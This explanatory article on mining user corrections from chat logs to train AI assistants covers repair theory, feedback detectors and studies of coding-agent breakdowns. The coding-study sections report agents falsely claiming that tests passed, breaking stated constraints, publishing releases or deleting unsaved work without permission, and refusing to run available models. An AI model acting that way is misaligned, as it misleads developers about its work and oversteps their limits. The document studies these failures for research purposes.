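# Misunderstanding as a feedback signal: how users' corrections can be used to improve AI assistants

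## How people signal a misunderstanding, and how assistants are trained

AI assistants sometimes misunderstand what a user is asking for. For example, a user types "Write a short introduction for Dr Patel", and the assistant writes the opening paragraph of a paper by Dr Patel. The user replies, "No, I meant what I'll say before she comes on stage." The assistant's developer can tell from that reply, without having asked the user, that the assistant misunderstood the request and roughly how.

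Developers improve assistants partly by collecting human judgements of answers. They have to pay for those judgements, while users write corrections for free in the course of their own work. But a user may object to a right answer, tolerate a wrong one, or realise what she wanted only after reading the answer. Developers therefore need to know when a user's reaction carries enough information about the answer to act on. Sociologists and psychologists studied such reactions between people decades before chatbots, and they had to distinguish several things that look alike in a chat log.

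### Repair

In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks used "repair" for what speakers do about a problem of speaking, hearing or understanding. They preferred it to "correction" because repair often doesn't involve correcting a mistake. For example, a speaker who pauses to search for a surname is repairing, though she has made no mistake. Speakers also leave many audible mistakes unrepaired. For chatbots, "correction" refers more narrowly to a message in which the user says or implies that the previous answer was wrong or missed what they meant, and often explains how to fix it.

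They also separated the person who starts a repair from the person who completes it, and their recordings contain every combination:

- The speaker does both: "this year, I mean this quarter".
- The speaker starts and the listener completes, as when a man cannot think of a Mr Watts's first name and his listener supplies "Dan Watts".
- The listener starts and the speaker completes. Dan says that Al is here today, Roger asks "He is?", and Dan amends it to "Well he was."
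- The listener does both, replacing the other person's "playing around" with "fooling around".

Speakers correct themselves far more often than others correct them. Speakers get the first chances to do so, during the sentence and just after it, while listeners mostly wait for the next turn. Listeners then tend to use one of a few kinds of response ("Huh?", "Who?", a repeated word, "You mean…?"), most of which leave the speaker to make the correction.

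In the Patel exchange, the misunderstood words are the user's own. She starts and completes the repair, so under this classification she is repairing her own request, although she seems to be correcting the assistant. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, called this third-position repair. The first turn contains the words that are misunderstood, the second reveals the misunderstanding, and in the third the first speaker corrects it. In one of his cases, a press officer at a civil defence headquarters asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open, and he starts pointing out shelters. She says, "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads." The engineer says "Oh!" and begins again with the roads.

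Turns that correct a misunderstanding have a fairly regular structure. They usually begin with "no", followed by a rejection of the misreading ("I don't mean X") and then the repair itself. The repair most often opens with "I mean" and contrasts with, rewords, specifies or explains what the speaker first said. Any of these parts can be missing. The repair lets the listener respond again, this time to what the speaker meant.

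Schegloff argued that the "no" in these turns starts a repair rather than expressing disagreement, because the speaker then clarifies her own earlier words. A user who writes "No, I meant the stage" is revising a request, while one who writes "No, she works in Leeds" is rejecting a statement in the answer. A developer who labels both cases "bad answer" will sometimes count a fair reading of a vague request as a mistake.

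Third-position repair also requires the speaker to understand the reply well enough to see that it rests on a misreading, and which one. People usually manage this, but they may still let the matter pass or ask again later as if for the first time. Schegloff warned that the absence of repair does not guarantee that the listener understood, and the same caution applies to every chat in which the user says nothing further.

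### Grounding

Repair, which deals with failures, is part of a wider activity called grounding, the joint work of establishing that one has been understood. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) divided each contribution to a conversation into a presentation phase, in which one person says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one of their examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "Have a car?" and answers "No" only after Alan says "Yeah". On their account, Alan had uttered a question the first time but had not yet succeeded in asking it.

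A speaker and listener aim for a shared belief that the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes", which Clark and Brennan called the grounding criterion. Taking down a telephone number, for example, needs more checking than gossip. Clark and Brennan also argued that people look for positive evidence of understanding rather than just waiting for signs of trouble. Three common forms of this evidence are an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", a relevant reply, and continued attention.

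Most of this evidence is lost in a typed chat. The assistant cannot see the user's nods and frowns, and even an "okay" takes a whole message, which prompts another answer. Clark and Brennan had already noticed that acknowledgements are harder to give by keyboard, because the typist cannot time them. The assistant is left mainly with the user's next message, if there is one. The user has probably got what she needed if she moves on to the next step, but she may have given up if she drops the subject.

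The same theory helps explain why people make incomplete requests. People try to minimise the combined effort of both parties, and saying something rough and then fixing it often takes less effort than composing something perfect. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, a 2023 study of these acts in language models, notes that users often arrive with a direct but possibly underspecified task, one that leaves open something the answer depends on. When people talk to each other, the listener helps fill the gap. Assistants have done less of this. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) analyses real conversations and finds that people were three times as likely as language models to clarify and sixteen times as likely to make follow-up requests. When an assistant guesses where a person would have asked, the user has to notice and correct a wrong guess.

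### Who misunderstood whom

In the Patel exchange the assistant misunderstood the user, and the user's next message shows which reading was wrong and which was right. Users can also misunderstand the assistant. Suppose an assistant understands a request and correctly explains that a library loan renews automatically unless another reader has reserved the book, and the user writes, "So I have to reserve it to renew it?" This message shows how the user interpreted the explanation, and is at most evidence that the explanation was unclear. The assistant now has to make the third-position repair. Barbara's "Have a car?" is a milder case, in which the listener knows she has not understood and says so.

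A developer who treats every objection as a mark against the answer's accuracy will get the library case wrong. Developers also can't always tell the direction of a misunderstanding from the objection. Schegloff reproduced a radio phone-in from the late 1960s in which the caller insisted that American troops were "there" for the United Nations. He meant Korea, but the host thought he meant Vietnam. Neither noticed, so each thought the other had the facts wrong, and by the end they were nearly shouting. The misunderstanding became clear only because the caller rang back with a page reference from an almanac. A transcript of the first call alone looks like a factual dispute unless the person labelling it notices that the two speakers are using "there" for different places.

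### Five kinds of reaction

Studies of chat logs need categories that annotators can apply quickly. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, proposed five, adapting the four negative ones from an earlier taxonomy, and Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, took them over. Applied to the Patel request, they look like this:

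| Type | Example of the user's next message | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Write what a host would say to introduce Dr Patel to an audience." | A clearer request, with no stated verdict |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, I wanted a speech, not part of her paper." | A verdict and a direction |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's wrong." | A verdict only |
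| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure her title goes first?" | A doubt or a gap |
| Praise | "Great, thanks!" | Approval, usually of the whole answer |

The scheme stays close to the wording of the message, which makes it easier to apply but causes some problems. A reader can recognize rephrasing only by also reading the earlier request. "Asking for clarification" counts as negative, although Don-Yehiya and colleagues concede that it often means the answer was going in the right direction. This category can also easily include questions from users who misread a good answer, so it mixes cases where the assistant misunderstood the user with cases where the user misunderstood the assistant.

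They dropped one type from the older taxonomy, in which the user ignores an error and carries on, reasoning that nobody can recognise it without already knowing that the answer contained an error. This type corresponds to a speaker in conversation deciding not to make a repair.

It is harder to distinguish feedback from ordinary follow-up requests. Liu and colleagues give "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as an example of feedback, since it implies that the plot fell short, but it could equally be the next step of a job that is going well. Schegloff describes a similar case between people. A researcher asks a receptionist whether she has a calendar, and she reaches for the one on her desk. He asks whether she has one that hangs on the wall. "Oh, you want one," she says. The researcher framed his second question as a further request rather than a repair, but it still revealed that she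 had misread the first.

### How developers train an assistant

To see what a developer could do with any of these messages, one needs a little of the machinery. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Regarded as a rule that turns a context into such probabilities, the model is called a policy, written π. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a request *x* is the product over its tokens:

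π(*y* | *x*) = π(*y*₁ | *x*) × π(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × π(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make some answers more probable and others less. After first training the model on very large amounts of text, developers usually continue with supervised fine-tuning. They collect requests paired with answers they want the model to give, and raise the probability of each token in those answers. This method requires an example of a good answer, which a user who only writes "That's wrong" hasn't provided.

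Comparisons are another source of evidence. A preference pair consists of a request, two answers, and a judgement about which is better. From many such pairs developers train a reward model, a second model that gives an answer a score *r* as people would. In the common formulation, the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)),

so that equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Training moves the scores until these predictions fit the recorded judgements.

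In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting policy, because the reward model's scores become unreliable for answers unlike those it was trained on.

The Patel exchange could supply a preference pair, with the stage speech as the better answer and the paragraph for the paper as the worse one. If the developer attaches the pair to the original seven-word request, the reward model learns to favour a speech for "an introduction for Dr Patel", though the next user may want the paragraph. If the developer attaches it to the request plus the correction, the judgement is sound, but the pair provides little training in how to handle the ambiguous request. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest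 making preference pairs out of rephrasings, on the assumption that the second answer is better than the first. But the second answer also responds to a clearer question, so some of its advantage may come from the user's wording.

### Feedback on request and feedback in passing

Explicit feedback is a judgement that someone gives on request, such as a thumbs-up, a rating or a ranking of two answers. Implicit feedback is evidence about an answer's quality from what the user does or says next, without being asked. Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call phrases like "that's wrong" explicit because the feedback is stated in the text, while Liu and colleagues call the same messages implicit. The second usage is more helpful for comparing the resources needed to collect feedback, which depend on whether anyone had to ask for it.

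Paying annotators for feedback is expensive, and asking users for it can disrupt what they are doing. Implicit feedback is already in the chat logs, although a person or a program still has to find it. Developers can also avoid human labour by having another language model grade the answers, but this introduces that model's biases, such as a tendency to rate long answers higher. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback found in chats is less exposed to such biases because a person wrote it. That seems right about the messages themselves, but the researchers used a language model to find and classify them, so its errors can still affect the results.

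The two kinds also cover different conversations. A developer can send annotators any answer, including one to which the user never replied, but a user's reaction exists only if she wrote a second message. However, the user knows what she meant by the Patel request, while an annotator has to guess.

Implicit feedback looks weakest on bias. Users correct an assistant when they expect a better answer, but they gain nothing by thanking it, so complaints greatly outnumber praise. The praised answers are also not a random sample of good ones. In two large collections of chats, Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read examples, they saw users praising the model for going along with requests it should have refused, sometimes to encourage it to go further. An annotator told to penalise harmful answers would have marked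 these down.

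## Finding corrections in conversation logs

Developers of a widely used assistant can read only a small fraction of its conversations, so they have a language model do most of the reading. The logs store each conversation as a list of messages marked as the user's or the assistant's. A model reads a conversation and labels every user message after the opening request, for example as praise, as one of the four kinds of complaint, or as no feedback. In a second pass, which some studies leave out, a model checks each label against the messages cited as evidence for it and discards the label if they don't support it. People then check a random sample of the remaining labels and count the mistakes.

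Precision and recall measure how well a detector works. Precision is the share of flagged messages that contain feedback, and recall is the share of messages containing feedback that the detector flags. People can estimate precision by reading only the flagged messages, but to estimate recall they also have to read messages the detector did not flag.

### Feedback in ordinary chats

Earlier annotators had labelled only selected turns, so Liu and colleagues labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations. They took 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where visitors compare chatbots, and 34 from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. Two of the researchers labelled about half of the conversations independently. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no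 better than chance. It was 0.70 for whether a turn contained feedback and 0.60 for which of the six labels applied. This is respectable agreement, but even careful readers with written guidelines disagreed about some turns. A few messages fit two labels, such as one in which the user praises an answer and then asks the model to continue from step 17.

More than half of users' later messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise. In the LMSYS conversations, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages did, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards.

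These rates are probably higher than in chats generally. The LMSYS conversations came from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who had already found feedback in them, and every conversation in the set had at least two user messages. By contrast, *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a search of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations that found feedback in 38,992, or just under 4%. That search counted conversations rather than turns, including any that ended after a single answer, and its automatic detector will have missed some feedback.

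To test how much feedback a detector misses, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, whole conversations along with some labelled examples, and compared its labels with their own. Its precision was 61.1% and its recall 35.9%. The prompt from the earlier study gave higher precision (76.0%) but lower recall (27.0%). The model found 69.2% of the feedback in three-message extracts whose last message always contained some, so much of the difficulty seems to come from labelling every turn of a full conversation.

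Suppose a developer runs this detector on 1,000 later turns, of which 500 contain feedback:

| | Detector flags the turn | Detector passes over it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn contains feedback | 180 | 320 | 500 |
| Turn contains no feedback | 114 | 386 | 500 |
| Total | 294 | 706 | 1,000 |

A developer who estimated the feedback rate by counting the detector's flags would get 29%, when the actual rate is 50%. If she trained on the flagged turns, nearly two in five of her examples would contain no feedback. Of the 294 flagged turns, 180 contain feedback, only 33 more than she could expect from picking 294 turns at random.

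The even split in this example is only an illustration. Liu and colleagues found feedback in 271 of 327 later turns, and their precision and recall cannot both be correct for those turns. At 35.9% recall, the detector would catch 97 of the 271 turns with feedback. A precision of 61.1% would then imply 62 false alarms, but only 56 turns had no feedback. They may have calculated the percentages over a different set of turns or averaged them across labels. The figures are good evidence that the detector was weak, but a developer should not use them to correct her own counts.

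### Newer detectors and the SWE-chat figures

More recent models do better, at least on the messages that programmers write to coding agents, which are assistants that can read and edit files and run commands. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected real sessions from developers who had installed Entire.io, a tool that records what the developer and the agent did and links it to the code they saved. The researchers sorted user messages into corrections, rejections ("undo that"), failure reports ("it's still crashing") and messages with no pushback.

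Two people who labelled 90 messages independently agreed on 88.9% of the four-way labels and 94.4% of the two-way labels, which only record whether a message is pushback. The researchers then tested about ten models against 100 labels that the two had settled together. GPT-5.4 did best, getting 74% of the four-way labels and 83% of the two-way labels right. The researchers labelled the dataset with Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller open model that got 67% and 79% right, because the detector has to read the whole session up to each message, which makes a large model expensive to run over tens of thousands of messages. About one in five of the two-way labels behind the published rates is therefore wrong. These accuracy figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4o-mini's precision and recall, but they suggest that models have improved and are still well short of people.

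Studies differ in what they count as a correction or as feedback, so even perfect detectors following their instructions would report different rates for the same logs. The SWE-chat instructions count "actually, let's do X instead" and "on second thought, skip the tests" as corrections, although in both cases the user may have changed their mind. They treat "change the button color to blue" as ordinary progress, whereas Liu and colleagues count a request to label the y-axis of a plot as feedback.

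In the September 2026 version of SWE-chat, users pushed back after 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%, so they objected in some way in 50.2% of turns. In the April version, the rates were 39% for pushback and about 5% for interruptions, or 44% together. These figures cover only sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Between the two versions, the dataset more than tripled in sessions and grew from 205 repositories (the project folders in which developers keep their code) to 707. Baumann and colleagues do not explain the rise in pushback. Claude Code's share of all sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%, but that cannot directly account for a rise within Claude Code sessions. A change in the kind of work might explain it. In the September data, users pushed back in 74% of messages about visual interfaces and 74% of messages about one kind of version-control problem,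 so a larger share of interface work would raise the overall rate even if the agent stayed the same.

Over the same months, the share of agent-written code that users saved rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Pushback and usable code therefore increased together, which makes the correction rate harder to use as a product metric. Users may push back more when they ask for more, or when they have learned that the agent responds well to correction.

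### From turns to episodes

A complaint can be hard to interpret without the earlier turns. A developer who writes "I told you not to" in her eighth message may be referring to an instruction in her third. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore had a model read each whole session and extract episodes, each covering one breakdown between developer and agent. They counted a breakdown only if the developer's own messages contained a correction or other pushback about it.

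The study covered 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of these, 5,785 came from SWE-chat and the rest from SpecStory, a tool that saves developers' chats with coding agents as text files. Some developers publish these files with their code. The two studies therefore share some data, so their evidence is not fully independent.

The researchers cut the middle out of long agent turns but kept every user message in full. GPT-5.4 then wrote a record for each apparent breakdown, with a description, a confidence score and quotations identified by turn number. After dropping low-confidence records, they had 29,896 episodes. In a second pass, GPT-5.4 checked whether the quotations supported each description and kept 16,118 episodes, or 53.9%.

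The researchers added this second pass after reading 100 extracted records and finding two recurring mistakes. In some records, the model had reported a breakdown because the agent departed from the model's own standard of good practice, although the developer had shown no dissatisfaction. In others, it had reported an agent error that nobody could confirm from the log, for instance because the log did not include the file under discussion. The prompt already included instructions to be cautious and quote evidence. But a quotation could be genuine without supporting the claim, so checking only that the quotations appeared in the log would not have caught these mistakes.

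Two people then reviewed 200 of the surviving episodes. Every quotation appeared word for word in its session, and 93% of the episodes were real breakdowns (95% confidence interval 89% to 96%). At that rate, roughly 1,100 of the 16,118 episodes would be false. The evidence on recall is weaker. Annotators read 30 sessions and rated how completely the pipeline had covered each one, giving an average of 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 2. This suggests that the pipeline missed little, but it doesn't show what percentage of breakdowns the pipeline found.

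The stricter method gives a much lower rate. In command-line sessions, most of them from SWE-chat, Tang and colleagues found about one episode for every twenty user turns, whereas Baumann and colleagues' April figure was pushback after 39% of turns. The rates differ partly because one episode can include several complaints, a developer's change of mind is not a breakdown, and the validation step removes doubtful cases that a turn-by-turn detector would keep. Each number may be reasonable for its own definition, but quoting either as "how often users correct coding agents" would be misleading.

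### What went wrong in the coding sessions

Tang and colleagues sorted the episodes into seven forms. An episode could have more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Form of breakdown | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violating a stated constraint | 38.33% | Turning a deliberately small database change into a full migration |
| Misreading the developer's intent | 26.95% | Building an endless scroll when the developer wanted separate pages |
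| Misreporting its own work | 22.58% | Claiming that an upload or a test succeeded when it had not |
| Writing faulty code | 17.82% | Breaking a feature that used to work |
| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.56% | Blaming stored temporary files for a fault in one source file |
| Going beyond the request | 10.20% | Editing code when the developer had only asked a question |
| Running faulty commands | 2.87% | Using the wrong file path |

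GPT-5.4 assigned these labels too. On a sample of 100 episodes, its labels matched two researchers' agreed labels 84% of the time. The researchers' initial labels had matched each other 79% of the time, so a better model might not have produced much cleaner categories.

Misread intent is the form closest to the Patel exchange. In 44.10% of these episodes, the developer had left out something important and the agent filled the gap with a plausible guess. In constraint violations, the agent usually had a clear instruction and failed to follow it. Counting every correction as a misunderstanding would mix these two problems, even though constraint violations, the larger group, aren't really about understanding.

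Most of the damage was minor. In 90.50% of episodes the developer lost only time or trust, and in 8.44% the agent did easily reversible harm to the system. In 11 episodes the harm was hard to undo. In several of those the agent had crossed an explicit limit, for example by publishing a release without confirmation or deleting the developer's unsaved work.

Only 1,504 episodes (9.33%) ended in a resolution visible in the session. In 91.49% of these, the developer had explicitly pushed back; in 5.52%, the developer said they had taken over; and in 2.99%, the agent corrected itself. The outcome of the other episodes is unknown, though many of the problems were presumably fixed, since developers who get working code tend to move on to the next task without saying that the last one is finished.

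The 91.49% figure is weak evidence for Tang and colleagues' conclusion that developers are the ones keeping agents safe, though they may be right. Their definition of an episode requires the developer to have objected, so the sample excludes mistakes that an agent notices and repairs before the developer says anything. The figure measures how complaints end when the log shows the ending, and we can learn little from it about how often agents catch their own mistakes.

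Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user turn fell by roughly 0.008 a month on a straight-line fit. Constraint violations and misreported work made up a growing share of episodes, while the shares of misdiagnosis, faulty code and overreach shrank. Because the overall rate fell, a growing share doesn't necessarily mean more frequent cases. Agents may have improved at everything, but more slowly at following constraints and reporting honestly. Tang and colleagues suggest that training is partly responsible. Rewarding an agent for code that passes tests is easier than rewarding it for respecting a developer's instructions or admitting that a job is unfinished.

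The trend in constraint violations is better supported than the rise in misreporting. It is statistically significant both for agents built into a code editor and for agents run from the command line. Misreporting also rose in both settings, but the rise is not significant in either alone. Command-line sessions made up a larger share of the later data, and misreporting was more common in them throughout (26.66% of episodes, against 20.36% in editors), so part of the overall rise could reflect where people were using agents. Newer models also arrived during the period, and the study cannot separate their effect from that of changing tasks.

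### What the logs leave out

A detector with perfect precision and recall would still find only the reactions that users typed. It would miss users who gave up, fixed the answer themselves, or never noticed that it was wrong.

SWE-chat leaves out sessions in which the developer abandoned everything the agent wrote, because Entire.io publishes a session only when the developer saves code from it. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes agents look more successful than they are. In discussing the April data, they also say that users rarely abandon sessions entirely, but the dataset can't support that claim because it leaves out many abandoned sessions. An ordinary chat log does include abandoned conversations, but it doesn't show why the user stopped replying.

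Users who repair the output themselves are easier to study in programming than elsewhere, because programmers keep successive versions of their code. When someone copies a chatbot's draft letter into a word processor and rewrites half of it, the chatbot's developer has no such record of the changes. In the April version of SWE-chat, users deleted 42.2% of the code that agents had produced before saving their work. For the later version, the researchers checked 100 deletions and found that 92 had not reappeared in another file or a different form. A deletion doesn't prove that the code was wrong, since a programmer may try an idea and drop it, but it does show discarded work that users' messages alone would not reveal.

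The most serious gap in correction data is the errors that nobody notices, because they include the ones users most need help with. For example, an agent may report that all tests passed when it never ran them. Tang and colleagues can count this error only if the developer checks and complains. If she believes the report and moves on to a new request, the exchange looks like a success in the log.

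These gaps distort comparisons as well as totals. Tang and colleagues point out that developers tend to complain when an agent breaks a rule or does too much, but may fix a small bug in the editor without mentioning it. Suppose there are 100 constraint violations and 100 small bugs, and developers complain about 80 of the violations and 20 of the bugs. The log would contain four times as many complaints about violations, although both problems were equally common. This could explain some of the lead that constraint violations have in the table above. A team that set its priorities by the number of complaints would neglect the bugs.

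The people in the logs are unrepresentative too. The developers in both coding studies chose to publish their sessions, which suggests that they are early adopters who are comfortable with agents. Private company code is missing from both studies. About 16% of the sessions in the September SWE-chat came from the repository of Entire.io, the company whose tool records the sessions.

### Why users hold back

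Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 users of conversational assistants to find out why people say so little when an answer disappoints them. Eleven worked at technology companies or universities and used assistants for demanding tasks such as coding and research. The other five, who included school teachers and retired people, mostly asked for recommendations or general facts.

The interviewees often began by repeating or rewording the request, which several attributed to laziness. If that failed, they started a new conversation, tried another company's assistant, or took a mediocre answer and finished the job by hand. One gave up if the assistant got basic things wrong more than twice, and another if a task wasn't working within 15 to 20 minutes. Some of the less experienced users hadn't known they could give feedback, and noted that ChatGPT had never asked them for any. A developer comparing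 correction rates might therefore see fewer corrections from beginners and wrongly conclude that the assistant served them better than it served experts.

Sharma and colleagues group the obstacles into four barriers, each involving both the assistant and the user. One is a loss of common ground. Ten of the 16 participants complained that assistants lose track of the goal in a long conversation, and restarting is often easier than explaining everything again. Another is the effort of checking answers. Assistants invent sources, and users who are short of time rely on a quick impression, so they may find nothing to object to.

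Users also struggle to explain their objections, particularly about style or visual layout, and assistants seldom ask what they meant. The last barrier is the amount of information. Assistants leave out some of what the user wanted or change things they weren't asked to change, while users reply with something like "try again", which gives the assistant almost no information about what to fix.

These accounts come from a small group, and people do not always remember their own habits accurately. But the accounts fit the logs, and they suggest that users leave out useful corrections partly because writing them takes effort. If so, users should give more corrections when the interface makes it easier.

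The researchers built FeedbackGPT, which looks like ChatGPT but adds several tools. Users can highlight a passage and comment on it, return to an earlier point in the conversation, compare two versions of an answer, and ask how the assistant interpreted their feedback. They can also send common instructions with one click or have a draft message checked for clarity. If they can't say what is wrong, they can open a side panel where the model asks them short questions until they have a usable instruction. The researchers did not retrain the underlying model.

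Twenty people then completed two writing tasks, one with ChatGPT and one with FeedbackGPT, in random order, and spent at least 20 minutes on each. The tasks drew on the participants' own experience, such as an application for a fellowship, so the model needed more information from them to do the tasks well. The researchers coded each feedback message on whether it referred to the goal, specified what to change, and was clearly worded.

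| Feedback messages | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the goal | 32.5% | 58.4% |
| Said specifically what to change | 65.9% | 90.6% |
| Were clearly worded | 77.6% | 84.9% |
| Average length | 242 characters | 585 characters |

The differences in goal, specificity and length were statistically significant, but the difference in clarity was not. Participants felt FeedbackGPT had helped them express themselves, but they still wrote messages such as "Need one more version". Some of the extra length may be quoted text, because FeedbackGPT sends each comment with the passage it refers to.

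The study tested all the tools together, so it cannot show which of them made the difference. In interviews, participants mostly credited the panel of questions and the comments attached to passages, which saved them from copying out the text they wanted to change. Such comments would also show a developer which sentence a user is correcting. In a typical log, she has to work out which part of a long answer "that's wrong" refers to.

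Participants did not rate their results or their productivity noticeably higher with FeedbackGPT. Nine of the 20 felt the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them, and some said the comments required more thought but also gave them more control. The participants were volunteers who had agreed to work on a task for a set time. In everyday use, someone who already finds it quicker to fix a paragraph herself could ignore the new tools, and the study does not show how many people would.

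## What a correction is evidence of

A developer with a perfect detector would still have to work out why each user objected. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe and replies "That's wrong" to the answer. The recipe may contain a mistake, or it may be a good recipe that she cannot use. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who requests a pasta recipe and only later says that it should be vegan. The table lists this kind of unstated requirement with five other explanations that would fit "That's wrong."

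| Why she objects | Example | Evidence that would support it | What training against the answer would teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant made a mistake | The recipe boils dried spaghetti for 40 minutes | The packet gives a different time | The right cooking time |
| The request was underspecified | The recipe serves four and she is feeding forty | She adds the number and accepts the next version | To guess a large party, when it should ask or state its assumption |
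| She changed her mind | She reads the recipe and decides she would rather have soup | Her new request conflicts with her old one | To avoid an answer that fitted the request |
| She is mistaken | She insists that a traditional Roman carbonara contains cream | Cookbooks contradict her, or she withdraws the objection | A false claim, and a habit of giving way |
| She wants something personal to her | She is vegan | She asks for the same thing in other chats, and most users don't | To give everyone vegan recipes |
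| She wants the assistant to drop a safeguard | The assistant won't include wild mushrooms that she can't identify | She objects to the refusal and is pleased when it goes | To ignore the danger |

These explanations can overlap. The vegan user, for example, also left something out of her request. Distinguishing the two cases still helps, because an assistant could sensibly ask anyone how many people they are cooking for, while her diet is a fact to remember about her.

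The rest of the conversation often doesn't show whether a correction was right. If a user wrongly says that carbonara needs cream and the assistant adds it, she will be as satisfied as a user who correctly pointed out a wrong cooking time and had it fixed. A developer can tell these cases apart only by consulting something outside the conversation, such as a cookbook. A cookbook can't show whether a user changed her mind, so to find that out the developer has to rely on what she wrote before and after the correction.

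People who can read the whole conversation still disagree about causes. In Tang and colleagues' coding study, two researchers chose the same causes for 65% of a sample of 100 breakdowns, and the same form for 79%. GPT-5.4 matched their agreed causes 72% of the time. In some of the breakdowns, agents refused to run AI models that were available to the developer, because the agents' knowledge was out of date. A language model judging such an exchange might have the same outdated knowledge and wrongly conclude that the developer was mistaken.

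### How often an objection means an error

When a user objects to an answer, the chance that the answer is wrong depends partly on how often the model is right overall, as Bayes' rule shows. In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, and users object to 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones.

| | Model is right 60% of the time | Model is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 400 | 100 |
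| Objections to wrong answers | 240 | 60 |
| Right answers | 600 | 900 |
| Objections to right answers | 60 | 90 |
| Probability that an objection means an error | 80% | 40% |

If *a* is the model's accuracy, *h* the share of wrong answers that users object to, and *f* the share of right answers that they object to, then

P(wrong | objection) = *h*(1 − *a*) / [*h*(1 − *a*) + *f a*].

An objection multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by *h*/*f*, which is six here. This raises the odds from 2:3 to 4:1 for the weaker model, but only from 1:9 to 2:3 for the stronger one. Once accuracy passes about 86%, most objections are to right answers. A developer who trained the stronger model against every answer that drew an objection would penalise 90 right answers to catch 60 wrong ones, even though users spot errors as well as they did with the weaker model.

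In practice, the rates at which users object to right and wrong answers will probably change along with the model. The errors that a stronger model still makes may be harder to spot. If users objected to only 30% of them, an objection would mean an error 25% of the time. Users who come to trust the model may also object to fewer right answers. If they objected to only 2% of right answers and still to 60% of wrong ones, an objection would mean an error 77% of the time. The rate of mistaken objections matters so much because nearly all of a strong model's answers are right. A developer cannot calculate either rate from a chat log, because she would also need to know how many right and wrong answers users let pass.

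An independent check makes it much easier to separate correct objections from mistaken ones. Suppose a test rejects 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the users' mistakes. Of the 150 answers from the stronger model that drew objections, the test would reject 54 of the 60 wrong ones and 9 of the 90 right ones. Answers that drew an objection and failed the test would be wrong 86% of the time, and those that drew an objection but passed would be wrong only 7% of the time. The objections are still useful, because without them the test would reject 90 wrong answers and 90 right ones, so only half of its rejections would be correct.

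Programmers can test code, and anyone can compare a factual answer with its sources, but no comparable check exists for whether a speech has the tone the user wanted. The calculation also depends on the user's mistakes being unrelated to the check's. If the check is a second language model that has learned the same popular misconception as the user, their agreement adds very little evidence.

An objection can also help locate the fault. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend planted errors in answers to 500 difficult requests, for instance by swapping a cause with its effect. They had two models revise each answer, with and without simulated feedback about the error. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 42.7% to 77.9%. With real complaints from chat logs, the rates rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53%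 for Qwen.

The results on real complaints are harder to interpret. A language model judged whether each revision had addressed the complaint, so a revision that obeyed a mistaken user could count as a success. The model's judgments also agreed only weakly with human ones (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). The results on planted errors are good evidence that accurate feedback helps a model revise, but neither experiment measured how often users' feedback is accurate.

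### Corrections as imperfect choices

The Bayesian example treats an objection as something that either happens or doesn't. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a more general account, which they developed for robots. They treat a person's reaction as a choice among the things she could have done, and assume that she is more likely to choose an option the better its result would be for her:

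P(*c* | *r*, *C*) = exp(β · *r*(ψ(*c*))) / Σ exp(β · *r*(ψ(*c*′))),

where the sum runs over every option *c*′ in *C*. The symbols have the following meanings:

- *r* is the reward function, a score for how much she wants each possible result. The developer doesn't know it and is trying to infer it.
- *C* is the set of reactions open to her, such as saying nothing, rephrasing or writing a correction, and *c* is the one she chose.
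- ψ is the grounding function, which maps each reaction to the behaviour it would lead to. If she says nothing, for example, the answer stays as it is.
- β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At zero she picks at random, and at very high values she almost always picks the best.

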